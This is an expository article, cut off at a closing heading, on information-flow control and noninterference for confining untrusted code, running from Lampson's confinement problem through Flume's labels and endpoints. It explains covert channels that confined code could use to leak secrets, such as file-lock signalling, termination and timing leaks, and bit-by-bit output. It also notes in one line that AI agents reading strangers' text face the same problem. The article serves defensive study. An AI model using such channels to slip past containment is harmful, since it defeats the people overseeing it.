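# Information-flow control and noninterference for containing untrusted software

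## What information-flow control adds to access control

Information-flow control is a family of techniques that limit where data may travel after a program has read it. The system labels each piece of data and each program that handles it, and blocks any movement that the labels forbid. People mainly use it to run untrusted software on private data.

Access control, the usual defence, decides which user or program may open which file. It does not restrict what a program does with the contents after reading them, which is why information-flow control is needed. Suppose Bob keeps a private page on a shared wiki. The wiki program must read the page to turn it into HTML and show it to him, so it gets permission to read it. The program must not send the page to anyone else, but the permissions cannot enforce that. A bug or a malicious plug-in could copy the page into a public file or post it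 to another site without violating any permission on the page.

In *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions*, Krohn, Yip and colleagues (2007) examined a real program of this kind, MoinMoin, which has over 91,000 lines of Python in 349 modules. MoinMoin checks read permission in 41 places across 22 modules, and write permission in 19 places across 12. A single forgotten check can expose a page, and public bug records listed at least five recent ways to bypass the checks. Site administrators also install third-party plug-ins, which run inside the same program with the same access.

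More careful programming would remove some of those bugs, but not the limit that Myers and Liskov (1997) describe in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*. Access control governs the release of information but not its propagation. Once Alice may read Bob's data, Bob cannot control how she passes it on. In a small system, Bob can protect his data by giving it only to code he trusts completely. That stops working as the system grows, because he must also trust any code the data might reach next.

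### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973) named this difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He described a customer who gives private input to a service, which is a program someone else owns, and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the input to the service's owner. Here, Bob is the customer and the wiki program is the service. A service can also harm its customer by computing wrong results, but the customer then has those results as evidence, whereas a leak generally leaves no trace. Lampson wanted a way to confine any program so that it could not leak, even if some programs would no longer work under confinement.

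Lampson's list of possible leaks starts with obvious ones. The service can remember the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file in the owner's directory, or send a message to a process that the owner controls. It can also encode a few bits in the bill, since the owner must receive a copy.

Lampson credits two further, less obvious examples to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories. In the first, the system never lets one program write a file while another has it open for reading. The service holds a file open to signal a 1 and closes it to signal a 0. The owner's program reads the bit by trying to open the same file for writing, which fails if the bit is 1 and succeeds if it is 0. Two more files serve as clocks, so that each side knows when the other is ready, and the service can send a stream of any length while only reading files. In the second example, the service varies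 how much it computes and how often it uses the disk, and another program measures how fast the machine is running. This channel is noisy and may be very slow, but a suitable code gets the data through as long as the service has any effect on performance.

Lampson sorted these into storage channels, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, "those not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load on the system. Later writers use "covert channel" more widely, for any way to pass information through a mechanism not meant for communication, which includes many storage channels.

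The simplest remedy is total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. Lampson rejected it as impractical because even reading a file means calling the operating system. He instead proposed a transitivity rule, under which any program that a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. The restriction follows the data from one program to the next, an idea that labels make systematic. He also required that the customer determine what the service puts into the billing and system-load channels, with the operating system slowing the program down or adding spurious disk activity to match. He admitted that the cost might be high and that some customers would prefer to limit how much could leak.

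### Labels as a lattice

Lampson's rules also required the confined program to keep no memory between calls. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, offered something more flexible: a service may keep what it likes as long as confidential information never reaches a place that is not confidential. Her model has objects that hold information, such as files, variables and users, and processes that move it. Each object has a security class, which is its label. She writes A → B when information in class A may flow into class B, and A ⊕ B for the class of anything computed from both. If a program computes a value from objects a₁, …, aₙ and stores it in b, the system must make sure that

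class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b).

Denning derives the rest from consistency. If a program may copy a to b and then b to c, it should also be allowed to copy a directly to c, so the relation → must be transitive. If it may store a + b in c, it should also be allowed to store a alone, because a + b equals a when b = 0. The class A ⊕ B must therefore lie at or above both A and B. It need not lie any higher, because if a and b may each flow into c separately, so may a value that depends on both. A ⊕ B is therefore the lowest class at or above both A and B, called their join. A finite set of classes with a lowest class and a join for every pair is a lattice.

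A tag is an opaque token that stands for one category of data, and a label is a set of tags. With two tags, a for Alice's private data and b for Bob's, there are four labels: {}, {a}, {b} and {a,b}. Information may flow from one label to another exactly when the first is a subset of the second, and the join of two labels is their union.

| From ↓ to → | {} | {a} | {b} | {a,b} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
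| {} | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| {a} | no | yes | no | yes |
| {b} | no | no | yes | yes |
| {a,b} | no | no | no | yes |

Public data may go anywhere, but Alice and Bob may not receive each other's data. A simple ranking from public to top secret could not express this, because it would have to place one of them above the other. *Laminar*, a paper on a later system of that name, gives an example that needs the fourth label, {a,b}. Alice and Bob want to schedule a meeting while keeping their calendars mostly secret. A program that reads both calendars takes this label and can then no longer write to the network or any other unlabeled output.

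The wiki program likewise takes the label {b} when it reads Bob's page. It may still write to objects whose labels contain b, but not to a public page or one of Alice's files. Denning describes this as decoupling the right to access information from the right to disseminate it.

The lattice also makes security easy to check. Because the flow relation is transitive, a sequence of operations is safe if each operation is safe, so there is no need to search through future sequences. By contrast, Denning cites a result by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman that when a system describes access rights in a matrix, it may in general be undecidable whether a right to some object will leak to a given process.

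### The secrecy rule and the integrity rule

David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula had already built rules of this kind into a model of the US Department of Defense's security policy, which they published in 1973. In their model, a process may not read data above its own level or write data to a lower level. If S(x) is the secrecy label of x, process p may read file f only if S(f) ⊆ S(p), and may write file g only if S(p) ⊆ S(g). Data can therefore move from f to g through p only if S(f) ⊆ S(p) ⊆ S(g), which means g's label must be equal to f's or more restrictive. Ordinary permissions include something like the read rule but lack the write rule.

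Secrecy rules don't stop a plug-in from changing the contents of Bob's page, so Bob also needs a rule about what may have influenced the page. K. J. Biba supplied one in 1977. An integrity label I lists endorsements. Suppose the tag v means "a trusted party has vetted this code or data". A process with v in its integrity label may read only from sources that also have v, and a process without v may not write to a file that has it.

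Krohn and Tromer, in *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System*, set the two rules side by side. Leaving aside special privileges, p may send a message to q only if

S(p) ⊆ S(q) and I(q) ⊆ I(p).

The second condition, I(q) ⊆ I(p), reverses the first. As data travels, it may gain secrecy tags but not lose them, and it may lose endorsements but not gain them. The second condition holds exactly when every endorsement missing from p is also missing from q. A missing endorsement therefore spreads just as a secret does, and a system can enforce both rules with the same mechanism. When a program combines two inputs, the result takes the union of their secrecy labels and the intersection of their integrity labels.

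### Explicit flows, implicit flows and what the labels miss

An explicit flow happens when a program directly transfers data, as in the assignment b := a or in writing Bob's text to a file. An implicit flow happens when a secret value determines whether the program takes some action. Denning's example is "if a = 0 then b := 0", where b is not 0 at the start. Anyone who reads b afterwards learns whether a was 0, even if the assignment did not run. Similarly, if the wiki program adds a full stop to a public page whenever Bob's page mentions a certain company, a reader who sees no added full stop learns that Bob's page does not mention the company.

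This defeats the obvious scheme of raising a variable's label whenever secret data affects an assignment to it. Denning gives an example from J. S. Fenton in which the variable a is secret, and b and c are public and false.

1. If a is false, set c to true.
2. If c is false, set b to true.

When a is true, the first line does nothing, so c stays false and public, and the second line sets b to true using only public data. When a is false, c becomes true and secret, the second line does nothing, and b stays false and public. Either way, b ends up equal to a, with a public label. A mechanism that tracks only the assignments that execute will miss this leak, because it depends on a skipped assignment.

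There are two broad solutions. A compiler can examine both branches before the program runs, the method that Denning and later Myers and Liskov favoured. Or the system can put one label on the whole process and apply the read and write rules above. If file labels are fixed, a process that has read a secret cannot write anything public, so it doesn't matter which branch it took. This method is coarse, because the process also cannot publish text unrelated to the secret.

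Neither method closes covert channels such as timing. Denning left system load out of her model, and Myers and Liskov left out timing. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes a covert channel as typically a side effect of trusted software that is working properly, so ordinary bug-fixing will not remove these channels.

A reference monitor checks every request a confined program makes to read, write or communicate, and allows or refuses it. The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. In the ordinary wiki, the TCB includes the whole application, since a bug almost anywhere in it might expose Bob's page. Flow control is worth the effort largely because it can remove most of those 91,000 lines from the TCB. The reference monitor and whatever it runs on stay in the TCB.

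### Who may grant an exception

If the secrecy rule is followed strictly, labels can only grow and secret data can never become public, which makes the system of little use. Someone must be able to declassify data by deliberately removing a secrecy tag. Older systems gave this power to a central authority. Krohn and Tromer describe a "security officer" who alone can create tags, remove them from secrecy labels or add them to integrity labels.

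The arrangement suited a military organisation, which owned the information, already sorted documents into a few levels and categories, and had one authority that both set the labels and cleared the people. A website has none of these features. New users arrive without notice, each with their own data, and Bob may decide at any time to show one page to Alice. If an officer had to approve every such decision, the officer would either become a bottleneck or approve requests without understanding them. Krohn and colleagues make the same point about servers that run many third-party applications, where no administrator can understand each application's detailed security logic.

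Myers and Liskov gave the power to release data to its owners. In their model, a label lists the data's owners and the readers each owner permits. The label {o1: r1, r2; o2: r2, r3} has two owners, and only r2 may read the data, because only r2 is on both lists. A program running with o1's authority may add readers to o1's list or remove o1's entry, but it cannot change o2's entry. If the wiki computes a result from both Alice's page and Bob's page, neither Alice nor Bob can release it alone.

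In their medical example, a patient's record starts with the label {p: p, H}, which means that the patient p owns it and that p and the hospital H may read it. A small program that the patient trusts removes the identifying details and, with the patient's authority, gives the rest to the researchers R under the label {R: p, R}. The researchers want to run a statistics package that someone else wrote, so they relabel the data {R: R, S}. The package S can now read the data but cannot release it, because it is a reader and not an owner. The package also uses a private database labelled {S: S}, so its result carries both policies, {R: R, S; S: S}, and only S can read it. S then removes its own policy so that the researchers can read the result, and the researchers remove theirs to publish it. The data passes through a package that the patient never inspected, but the patient has to trust only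 the extraction program and the researchers' judgement that the published figures identify nobody.

The weak point is now the code that declassifies data. If the extraction program leaves a name in the record, the name can go wherever the record's new label allows. Myers and Liskov also note that declassification lets information flow against the lattice by design, so noninterference, the requirement that secrets make no difference to what an outsider sees, cannot hold for their whole system as it stands. They also assume that the underlying platform is trusted. Even so, most later work on untrusted applications starts from their version, called decentralised information-flow control (DIFC), including Flume, the Linux-based system that Krohn and colleagues built.

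Anyone who wants to contain a program like Bob's wiki has to start by stating precisely what it must not reveal. They then assign labels and privileges to the running processes, write the few exceptions the application needs, and check the design for leaks of its own. Next, they choose which layer of the machine will enforce the design and divide the program so that little of it needs to be trusted. Finally, they look for channels that the model leaves out, above all timing and shared hardware. AI agents raise a newer form of the same problem, since they read text from strangers while holding their users' private data, and the same steps apply in the same order.

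## Stating the requirement as noninterference

The Bell–LaPadula read and write rules describe a mechanism, and a system can follow them exactly and still leak information. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) gives two ways this can happen. The rules never define "read" and "write", so a builder can swap their meanings. Programs can also pass information through the permission tables, which the original model does not treat as storing data. Judging whether the rules work requires a separate statement of what they should achieve.

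*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) states the requirement as noninterference. Bob does not interfere with a stranger if nothing Bob does changes any output that the stranger later sees. This definition doesn't mention files, permissions or labels, so it can be used to test any mechanism.

### Two runs that must look the same

Rushby's version of the definition uses a simple machine. It starts in a fixed state s₀, accepts actions one at a time and returns an output for each. Every action belongs to a domain, which is a user, a program or a group of them with the same label, and a policy lists which domains may influence which. For an observer u, take any sequence of actions α and delete every action by a domain that may not influence u. Rushby writes purge(α, u) for what remains. The system is secure if, for every α and every action a that u might take next,

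output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, u)), a),

where run(s₀, α) is the state that the machine reaches after α. Rushby describes the action a as an experiment: u does something, looks at the result and tries to work out whether the deleted actions ever happened. If Bob edits his private page and a stranger then searches the wiki, the search must return what it would have returned had Bob stayed away.

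For a deterministic machine, noninterference requires any two runs with the same low inputs to produce the same low outputs, even if their high inputs differ. Purging the high inputs from either run leaves the same input sequence. Each run must produce the same low outputs as that purged sequence, so the two runs' low outputs must match.

Purging deletes only actions, so it can miss leaks of secrets that are already stored. If Bob's page is on the disk when the machine starts, it is there in both runs, and a program that prints it to everyone passes. To catch this leak, a specifier has to count the stored page as a high input and vary it between runs. To state integrity, a specifier only has to change the roles, making the plug-in's actions high and the contents of Bob's page low. The page must then be the same whatever the plug-in does.

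Three short programs show how the test works. In each, h is secret, l is public, `out` prints a value the observer can see, and `skip` does nothing.

- **Copy:** `l := h; out l`
- **Branch:** `(if h = 0 then l := 1 else l := 2); out l`
- **Loop:** `(while h = 0 do skip); out 1`

Copy fails because it prints 3 when h is 3 and 4 when h is 4. Branch also fails, because it prints 1 when h is 0 and 2 when h is 5. The observer learns only whether h is 0, but noninterference forbids even small leaks. If both branches set l to 1, the program would pass even though it still branches on a secret, because noninterference restricts only the outputs. Loop prints 1 if h is not 0 and otherwise runs forever without printing anything. It passes unless the specifier counts silence as something the observer can see.

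### Why no single log can confirm it

Suppose an auditor has a complete log of one run of Branch, which shows that the secret h was 0 and that the program printed 1. A harmless program that prints 1 in both branches could leave the same log. To tell the two programs apart, the auditor has to know what would have happened if h had been different.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009) generalized this point in *Hyperproperties*. They call the record of one run a trace and model a system as the set of all its traces. A trace property is a condition that each trace meets or fails by itself. Access control is one, since an auditor can check every operation in a log against the permissions in force at that moment. "Never write to the network after reading a file" is another. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, a condition on the whole set of traces, because whether one trace is acceptable depends on which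 other traces the system has.

A single pair of runs can refute noninterference for a deterministic program that always finishes, but no modest number of matching pairs can establish it. To be certain about a 32-bit secret, a tester would need more than four billion runs for each public input, and Bob's page is far longer than 32 bits. Random testing is especially weak against untrusted code, because its author can make it leak only when the page contains a particular phrase.

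Proof is the alternative, and some approaches build on familiar methods. One is self-composition, which Clarkson and Schneider credit to Barthe and colleagues. It makes a copy P′ of a program P with every variable renamed, then runs P followed by P′ as a single program. If l = l′ at the start, then l = l′ must hold at the end, whatever h and h′ are. This is an ordinary claim about one program, so standard verification tools can be used to try to prove it. For Branch, the claim fails when h is 0 and h′ is 5. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) instead extended temporal logic, a language for describing how a run unfolds over time, so that a formula can refer to several runs at once. They also built a prototype checker for part of the new logic.

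Rushby's unwinding theorem, a version of one by Goguen and Meseguer, replaces whole runs with single steps. For each observer, group together the states that look alike to that observer. The system is then secure if three conditions hold:

1. States that look alike to an observer give the same output to that observer's actions.
2. If two states look alike to an observer, they still look alike after the same action in both.
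3. An action by a domain that may not influence the observer leaves the state looking as it did before.

The rest of the proof is by induction on the length of the run. Rushby used the theorem to prove that the read and write rules ensure noninterference, provided that permissions never change, an action's results depend only on locations its domain may read, and the action changes only locations its domain may write. If labels can change while the system runs, each operation that changes them needs a further proof.

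A reference monitor observes only the current run, so it cannot test noninterference directly. It has to enforce a trace property strict enough to guarantee noninterference, such as the read and write rules, and will therefore block some harmless actions.

### Whether the observer notices silence and delay

Termination-insensitive noninterference compares only pairs of runs that both finish. Loop passes, because every run that finishes prints 1. Termination-sensitive noninterference also requires that both runs finish or neither does, so Loop fails.

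The sensitive form is the better guarantee, but many tools enforce the insensitive one. No general method can tell whether a loop will end, so a sensitive checker has to restrict loops more severely than most programmers would accept. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (Cecchetti, 2025) reports that existing checkers either require every loop condition to be public or forbid any public output after a loop whose condition is not public.

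People usually defend the insensitive form by saying that a program reveals at most one bit by hanging, which is true if the program runs once and prints only at the end. *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, 2008) challenged this defence for programs that print as they run. For example, a program can count upwards, print a zero at every step and hang when the counter reaches the secret h, so that the number of zeros equals h. Such a program can leak a 32-bit integer in under six seconds. It still satisfies progress-insensitive noninterference, the form of the definition that tools commonly apply to programs with running output, because that form requires only that the shorter of two outputs match the beginning of the longer. Cecchetti adds that a service that restarts automatically after hanging can leak a little more on each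 run.

The termination-sensitive form is also harder to test. Two runs that finish with different outputs still refute it, but no finite observation can show that one run finishes and the other never does. As Clarkson and Schneider point out, a run that has not finished may still finish with the same output as the other.

The specifier must also decide whether the observer has a clock. A program that prints 1 immediately when h is 0, and after ten seconds otherwise, passes even the termination-sensitive test, but it fails if the time of each output counts as part of the output. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (Eggert and van der Meyden, 2018) uses an observer without a clock, who remembers his own actions and each change in what he sees, but not how long anything lasted. This simplifies the mathematics, but a stranger on the network can usually time a reply. In his lecture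 slides, Chong, of Harvard University, ties the choice to the threat model, because the more ways an adversary can interact with a system, the more channels the definition must cover. The channels he lists include time, heat, noise and power consumption.

### Systems that make arbitrary choices

When several processes share a machine, the scheduler may run them in a different order each time. Two runs with identical inputs can then print different output for reasons unrelated to any secret, so the plain two-run test fails.

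Observational determinism keeps the strict test and requires the system to look deterministic to the low observer. This rules out even harmless variation in public output, which is a real drawback for a busy server. Generalised noninterference concerns only what is possible. For any two runs of the system, there must be a third with the high inputs of one and the low events of the other, so that nothing the observer sees excludes a high input. *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions* presents this condition as a relaxation of separability, which few real systems satisfy. Separability requires everything the low user might see to be compatible with everything the high user might do.

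A specification can satisfy a definition based on possible behaviours even though a program that implements it leaks. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that prints 0, 1 or the secret bit h, choosing arbitrarily. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever h is, so the system satisfies the definition. But the specification also permits a programmer to implement the arbitrary choice by always printing h, which leaks the secret on every run. Observational determinism does not have this problem, because a system that satisfies it will still satisfy it after behaviours are removed. Generalised noninterference is also hard to refute by testing, because the third run it requires may exist even if nobody has seen it.

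Even if the programmer changes nothing, the output probabilities may reveal the secret. Suppose the system prints the secret bit h with probability 98%, and 0 and 1 with probability 1% each. Both outputs are possible whatever h is, but the printed bit equals h 99% of the time. Probabilistic noninterference rules this out by requiring that the probability of each sequence of low outputs not depend on the secret. To apply it, the specifier must know the probabilities, which is often unrealistic for a scheduler.

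Eggert and van der Meyden suggest avoiding some of these difficulties by modeling the source of the variation as an extra agent. The scheduler's decisions then become inputs, the system is deterministic again, and the policy must state explicitly which agents the scheduler may influence. Krohn and Tromer instead state the requirement for Flume in a process algebra, a notation for systems of concurrent processes.

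### Flows through a named intermediary

All the definitions so far suit a lattice, where permission to flow is transitive, but some requirements are not transitive. Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts messages before they reach a network. Plaintext arrives on its Red side. Message bodies go through an encryption unit called Crypto, headers go through a unit called Bypass because the network has to read them, and both come out on the Black side. Red may influence Crypto and Bypass, and they may influence Black, but Red must never influence Black directly. Similarly, in a military system with a Downgrader, a trusted component that releases documents to lower levels, information may flow down only through the Downgrader.

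Ordinary noninterference cannot express this requirement. If the policy forbids Red to influence Black, the device is useless, because what reaches Black must be the same whether or not any message arrived. A policy that allows the influence also allows Red to send plaintext straight to the network.

Haigh and Young found a workable definition, which Rushby made precise. When purging a run, delete a high action only if no permitted chain of later actions could have carried its effects to the observer. Suppose that a small release program is the only permitted route from Bob to the public, and that events happen in this order:

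1. Bob edits his page.
2. The release program publishes a summary.
3. Bob edits his page again.
4. A stranger reads the summary.

Ordinary purging deletes both of Bob's edits, so the summary could not depend on anything Bob wrote. The revised rule keeps the edit in step 1, because the release program acted after it, and deletes the edit in step 3. The stranger may therefore learn about Bob's earlier text but not about his later changes. This requirement is called intransitive noninterference, and it is equivalent to ordinary noninterference when the policy is transitive.

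The definition was hard to get right. Goguen and Meseguer's own attempt failed, and Rushby argued that a theorem of Haigh and Young's was probably wrong or of little use. He had a machine check his own proof. Van der Meyden later found that Rushby's definition still accepts some systems that leak the order of events, and proposed a stronger one. Even so, Eggert and van der Meyden list several large projects that have verified intransitive policies for separation kernels, small operating-system kernels that keep components apart.

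Intransitive noninterference restricts where information may leave but doesn't limit how much of it leaves. Rushby's policy doesn't stop Bypass from forwarding a whole message as if it were a header. He treats the correct behaviour of Crypto and Bypass as a separate problem that still has to be solved.

### Explicit secrecy

Many practical tools enforce a weaker requirement than noninterference. Taint tracking, which carries labels along with data as a program copies and combines it, usually ignores the effect of branches. Perl and Ruby have it built in, and TaintDroid uses it to catch phone apps that send private data to third parties. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues asked in *Explicit Secrecy* what such a tool guarantees when it works correctly.

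Explicit secrecy separates a program's control, which determines the next step, from its data. Each run is reduced to a fixed list of what each step did to the data and what it printed, leaving out the tests that chose those steps. A program satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every run, replaying this list with any other secret produces the same outputs.

When h is 0, Branch's list is "set l to 1, print l", and replaying it always prints 1. For any other h, replaying the list always prints 2. Branch therefore passes, even though which list it produces reveals whether the secret h is 0. The table compares the verdicts on all three programs.

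| Program | Termination-sensitive noninterference | Termination-insensitive noninterference | Explicit secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | fails | fails | fails |
| Branch | fails | fails | passes |
| Loop | fails | passes | passes |

*We are Family*, by Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld, describes tools along this scale, from those that track data alone to those that also track control. However, a program can satisfy noninterference and still fail explicit secrecy. For example, a program that prints h when h is 0, and prints 0 otherwise, always prints 0, so it satisfies noninterference. It fails explicit secrecy because replaying the step "print h" with another secret prints something else. Schoepe and colleagues therefore call the two properties incomparable, though for most purposes explicit secrecy is the weaker guarantee.

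Explicit secrecy may be enough for honest code with bugs, but it is a poor requirement for containing untrusted code. A malicious plug-in can go through Bob's page one bit at a time, printing 1 if the bit is set and 0 if it is not. Every value it prints is a constant, so the plug-in satisfies explicit secrecy while publishing the whole page.

### The objection that noninterference is too strict

A login program has to tell the user whether a password is correct. If it runs twice with the same guess but different stored passwords, only one of which matches, it gives different answers and so fails the two-run test. Any program that publishes an average of private records fails too. If noninterference rules out programs that everyone needs, it seems to be the wrong requirement.

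The objection is correct about whole programs, since few useful ones have public outputs that are completely independent of their secret inputs. A weaker definition, such as explicit secrecy, would accept the login program if the programmer writes the check as a branch that prints one of two constants. But explicit secrecy would also accept the plug-in that publishes Bob's page bit by bit, because the definition cannot distinguish a leak intended by the designer from one intended by the attacker.

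Cecchetti gives an example that both the strict and the lax definitions handle badly. A phone app shows nearby attractions on a map. The phone obtains the user's exact location and general region, and the app author's code builds the map, sending only the region to a server. If the signal is poor, the phone might hang while finding the location, which reveals a little about where the user is. The author's code might also hang on purpose when the user is in certain places, to reveal the location. Progress-sensitive noninterference breaks the app by forbidding the harmless hang, while the progress-insensitive form permits the malicious one.

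The better approach is to keep the strict requirement and name each exception. In Rushby's terms, the password check becomes an intermediary like the Downgrader, and the stored password may influence the login screen only through it. In Cecchetti's system, the program marks the points where hanging is allowed to reveal information, and a compile-time check rejects any mark that would let the attacker control the leak. An algorithm can automatically place as few marks as possible, so a reviewer has a short list to inspect.

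A named exception can still be unsafe. If the password is a four-digit PIN and the check allows unlimited guesses, an attacker will find it within 10,000 tries. The system also needs rules for who may write exceptions and under what limits. But the reviewer knows which lines to examine, and every flow that doesn't pass through them remains forbidden.

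## Giving labels and privileges to processes in Flume

Flume extends Linux to apply decentralised information-flow control to ordinary programs. It labels whole processes (running copies of programs) and does not track data inside them. This is coarse, but it works for programs in any language, and Krohn and colleagues wanted to contain existing software such as the MoinMoin wiki.

A Flume application has a large untrusted part, which does most of the processing and may contain no label code, and a small trusted part, which sets up the labels and holds the rights to make exceptions.

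### Tags, labels and privileges

Each process p has a secrecy label S(p) and an integrity label I(p). For each tag in S(p), Flume assumes that p has received data protected by that tag, even if it has not. Files also have both labels, which are fixed at creation.

Any process can create a tag. Flume picks the new tag t at random from a very large set and gives the creator two privileges, which the Flume papers call capabilities: t+, the right to add t to its own labels, and t−, the right to remove it. A process with both has dual privilege for t. It can give up either privilege, or pass it to any process it may send messages to.

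Flume also keeps a set of privileges that every process shares. A tag's creator decides whether to add t+, t− or neither to this set, which determines what the tag can be used for.

| Policy | Shared by every process | Reserved for the creator and those it chooses | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export protection | t+ | t− | Anyone may read the data, but few may release it |
| Read protection | neither | t+ and t− | Few may read the data or release it |
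| Integrity protection | t− | t+ | Anyone may give up the endorsement, but few may grant it |

Export protection is the usual choice for a page like Bob's. Any process on the machine can add the tag and read the page, but it then cannot pass on the contents by any route that Flume controls. Read protection is stricter because it also restricts which processes can read the page. This gives some defence against covert channels, since a process cannot leak contents it has never read.

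Processes could use the shared set to send messages, so Krohn and Tromer describe two restrictions on it. A process can put a privilege into the set only when it creates the tag. Otherwise two processes could agree on a tag in advance, and one could signal a bit by sharing or not sharing the privilege for that tag. A process can also check whether a particular privilege is in the set, but it can't list the set's contents. If it could, it could watch the set grow while another process created tags.

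Privileges also have to outlast the processes that hold them. If the only process with b− exited, nobody could release Bob's page again. Flume therefore keeps a permanent registry that matches privileges to long random strings, and a process that presents the right string gets the matching privilege. A website can store the string in the user's browser cookie and have it expire after one session.

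### The rules for changing labels and sending messages

Write O(p) for all the privileges that p can use, including the shared ones. A change to either of p's labels, from L to L′, is safe if

{t+ : t ∈ L′ − L} ∪ {t− : t ∈ L − L′} ⊆ O(p).

Process p needs t+ for every tag t it adds and t− for every tag t it removes. Flume changes a process's labels only when that process requests the change, because automatic changes can leak information.

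The message rule has to allow for privileged processes. In their conference slides, Krohn and colleagues describe a database that serves one wiki process with Alice's tag a and another with Bob's tag b. The database has an empty secrecy label and dual privilege for both tags. Under the ordinary secrecy rule, it would have to add a to its label, receive Alice's message, remove a, and then do the same with b for Bob. Because the database has the right to make these changes, Flume lets it receive both messages without making them.

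Let D(p) be the set of tags for which p has dual privilege. The lowest secrecy label that p could temporarily adopt for sending is S(p) − D(p), and the highest that q could adopt for receiving is S(q) ∪ D(q). The same reasoning applies to integrity in reverse, so a message from p to q is safe if

S(p) − D(p) ⊆ S(q) ∪ D(q) and I(q) − D(q) ⊆ I(p) ∪ D(p).

In words, the ordinary secrecy and integrity rules still apply, except to tags for which one of the two processes has dual privilege.

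Reading a file counts as a message from the file to the process, and writing counts as a message to the file. Flume treats the network, a terminal, a printer or anything else outside its control as a process with empty labels and no privileges of its own. A process can therefore send to the network only if it has dual privilege for every tag in its secrecy label.

### Bob's page, worked through

A trusted process creates the tag b, gives b+ to every process, and gives b− to one small release program that sends Bob's pages only to Bob's browser. Bob's page has the secrecy label {b}. The wiki process starts with an empty secrecy label and only the shared privileges, so it has dual privilege for no tags. The release program also has an empty secrecy label, but it has both b+ and b−, so its dual-privilege set is {b}.

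| Message | Secrecy condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Page to wiki, before the wiki adds b | {b} ⊆ {} | blocked |
| Page to wiki, after the wiki adds b | {b} ⊆ {b} | allowed |
| Wiki to network | {b} ⊆ {} | blocked |
| Wiki to release program | {b} ⊆ {} ∪ {b} | allowed |
| Release program to network | {} ⊆ {} | allowed |

The wiki cannot remove b from its label, because it lacks b−. It also cannot avoid the restriction by sending the page through another process that lacks b−, because that process must have b in its own label to receive the data and is then under the same restrictions as the wiki. Bob therefore has to trust the release program, Flume and Linux, but not the wiki's code.

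Suppose that Alice protects her data with a tag a in the same way, and that a wiki process with the label {a,b} computes something from both pages. Bob's release program cannot initially receive the result, because {a,b} is not a subset of {b}. Since a+ is shared, the program can add a to its own label and then receive the result. But it cannot remove a, so it cannot send the result to the network. It can only pass the result to Alice's release program, which has a− and can send it out. Releasing the result therefore requires both b− and a−, which here belong to different programs. A single program could release the result if Alice and Bob each gave it their privilege.

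Krohn and colleagues apply this to scheduling a meeting. Bob starts a program with the label {a,b} and the privilege b−. It reads both calendars, finds times when both people are free, removes b from its label and writes the times to a file labelled {a}. Alice can export that file but Bob cannot, even though his own program wrote it, because the list of times reveals something about Alice's calendar. Alice then chooses a time and sends it back in a file labelled {b}.

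For integrity, the guarded privilege is the right to add the tag. Suppose an administrator, Charlie, wants to edit his machine's startup script, but other users keep installing software and he isn't sure which editor he will get. A certifying program creates the tag v, shares v− (the right to remove it) and keeps v+ (the right to add it). It then starts Charlie's editor with the integrity label {v} but without v+. If the editor tries to load a library with no endorsement, Flume blocks the read because {v} ⊆ {} is false. The editor may remove v from its label and load the library, but it can't add v again, and it can't write to the script without v because the script has the integrity label {v}.

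### Endpoints for files and sockets

Unix programs communicate through file descriptors, which are handles for open files, pipes and sockets. Most of these channels carry some information in both directions, even when data appears to move in only one. If a program writes to a pipe faster than another program reads from it, Linux makes the writer wait. If the reader exits, the writer gets an error. A process that has read Bob's page could therefore send bits back to a public process by pausing and resuming its reading.

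To prevent this, Flume has to hide those signals from the writer. It accepts everything the writer sends and discards whatever does not fit in the buffer. It must also discard forbidden messages without reporting them, because a report would carry information. A program that relies on ordinary pipes can then lose data for no visible reason.

Krohn and colleagues dealt with this by giving each file descriptor an endpoint, which has labels of its own. An endpoint's labels start as copies of the process's labels, and the process may change them within limits. An endpoint e that p uses for writing may leave out one of p's secrecy tags only if p has dual privilege for it. An endpoint f that q uses for reading may have an extra secrecy tag only if q has dual privilege for that tag. Flume lets data pass from e to f if S(e) ⊆ S(f), so

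S(p) − D(p) ⊆ S(e) ⊆ S(f) ⊆ S(q) ∪ D(q),

and the message rule holds for the two processes. The integrity conditions work the same way with the inclusions reversed.

In Bob's case, the release program labels its end of the pipe from the wiki {b}. The wiki's endpoint has the same label, so data and signals can pass both ways, as in a normal pipe. The label on the release program's network endpoint stays empty. Bob's data can enter the release program only through a descriptor that the programmer has deliberately marked, which makes an accidental release less likely.

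Endpoints also make errors easier to find. Whether an endpoint's labels are legal depends only on the process's own labels and privileges, so Flume can report a mistake without revealing anything about another process. Suppose a process opens a public file for writing and then asks to add Bob's tag, which it cannot remove. Flume immediately refuses the label change and explains why. The process should close the file first. However, the 2007 implementation could not reliably tell when a process had closed a file, so it treated every opened file as open until the process exited.

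Network connections have fixed endpoints with empty labels, so a process with an open connection cannot add any tag for which it lacks dual privilege. In the example with two consents, Bob's release program would need a helper without a network connection to handle data labelled {a,b}.

File names can leak secrets too. A process labelled {b} may not create a file in a public directory, because anyone could see the new name. Instead, a process can create an empty file labelled {b} before it adds b to its own label, and fill in the contents afterwards. It can also use a special directory that Flume provides for each combination of labels.

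Flume enforces these rules with a reference monitor that runs as an ordinary program, outside the Linux kernel. A small kernel module stops confined processes from making most system calls (requests to the operating system) directly. A modified C library redirects those calls to the monitor, which checks the labels and carries out the permitted ones. Flume also replaces Linux's process numbers with random ones, because Linux assigns them in sequence and a process could signal to another by using them up. Flume adds about 21,500 lines of code to the trusted computing base, which also includes Linux. HiStar, an operating system built for flow control, needs much less trusted code.

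### Moving MoinMoin to Flume

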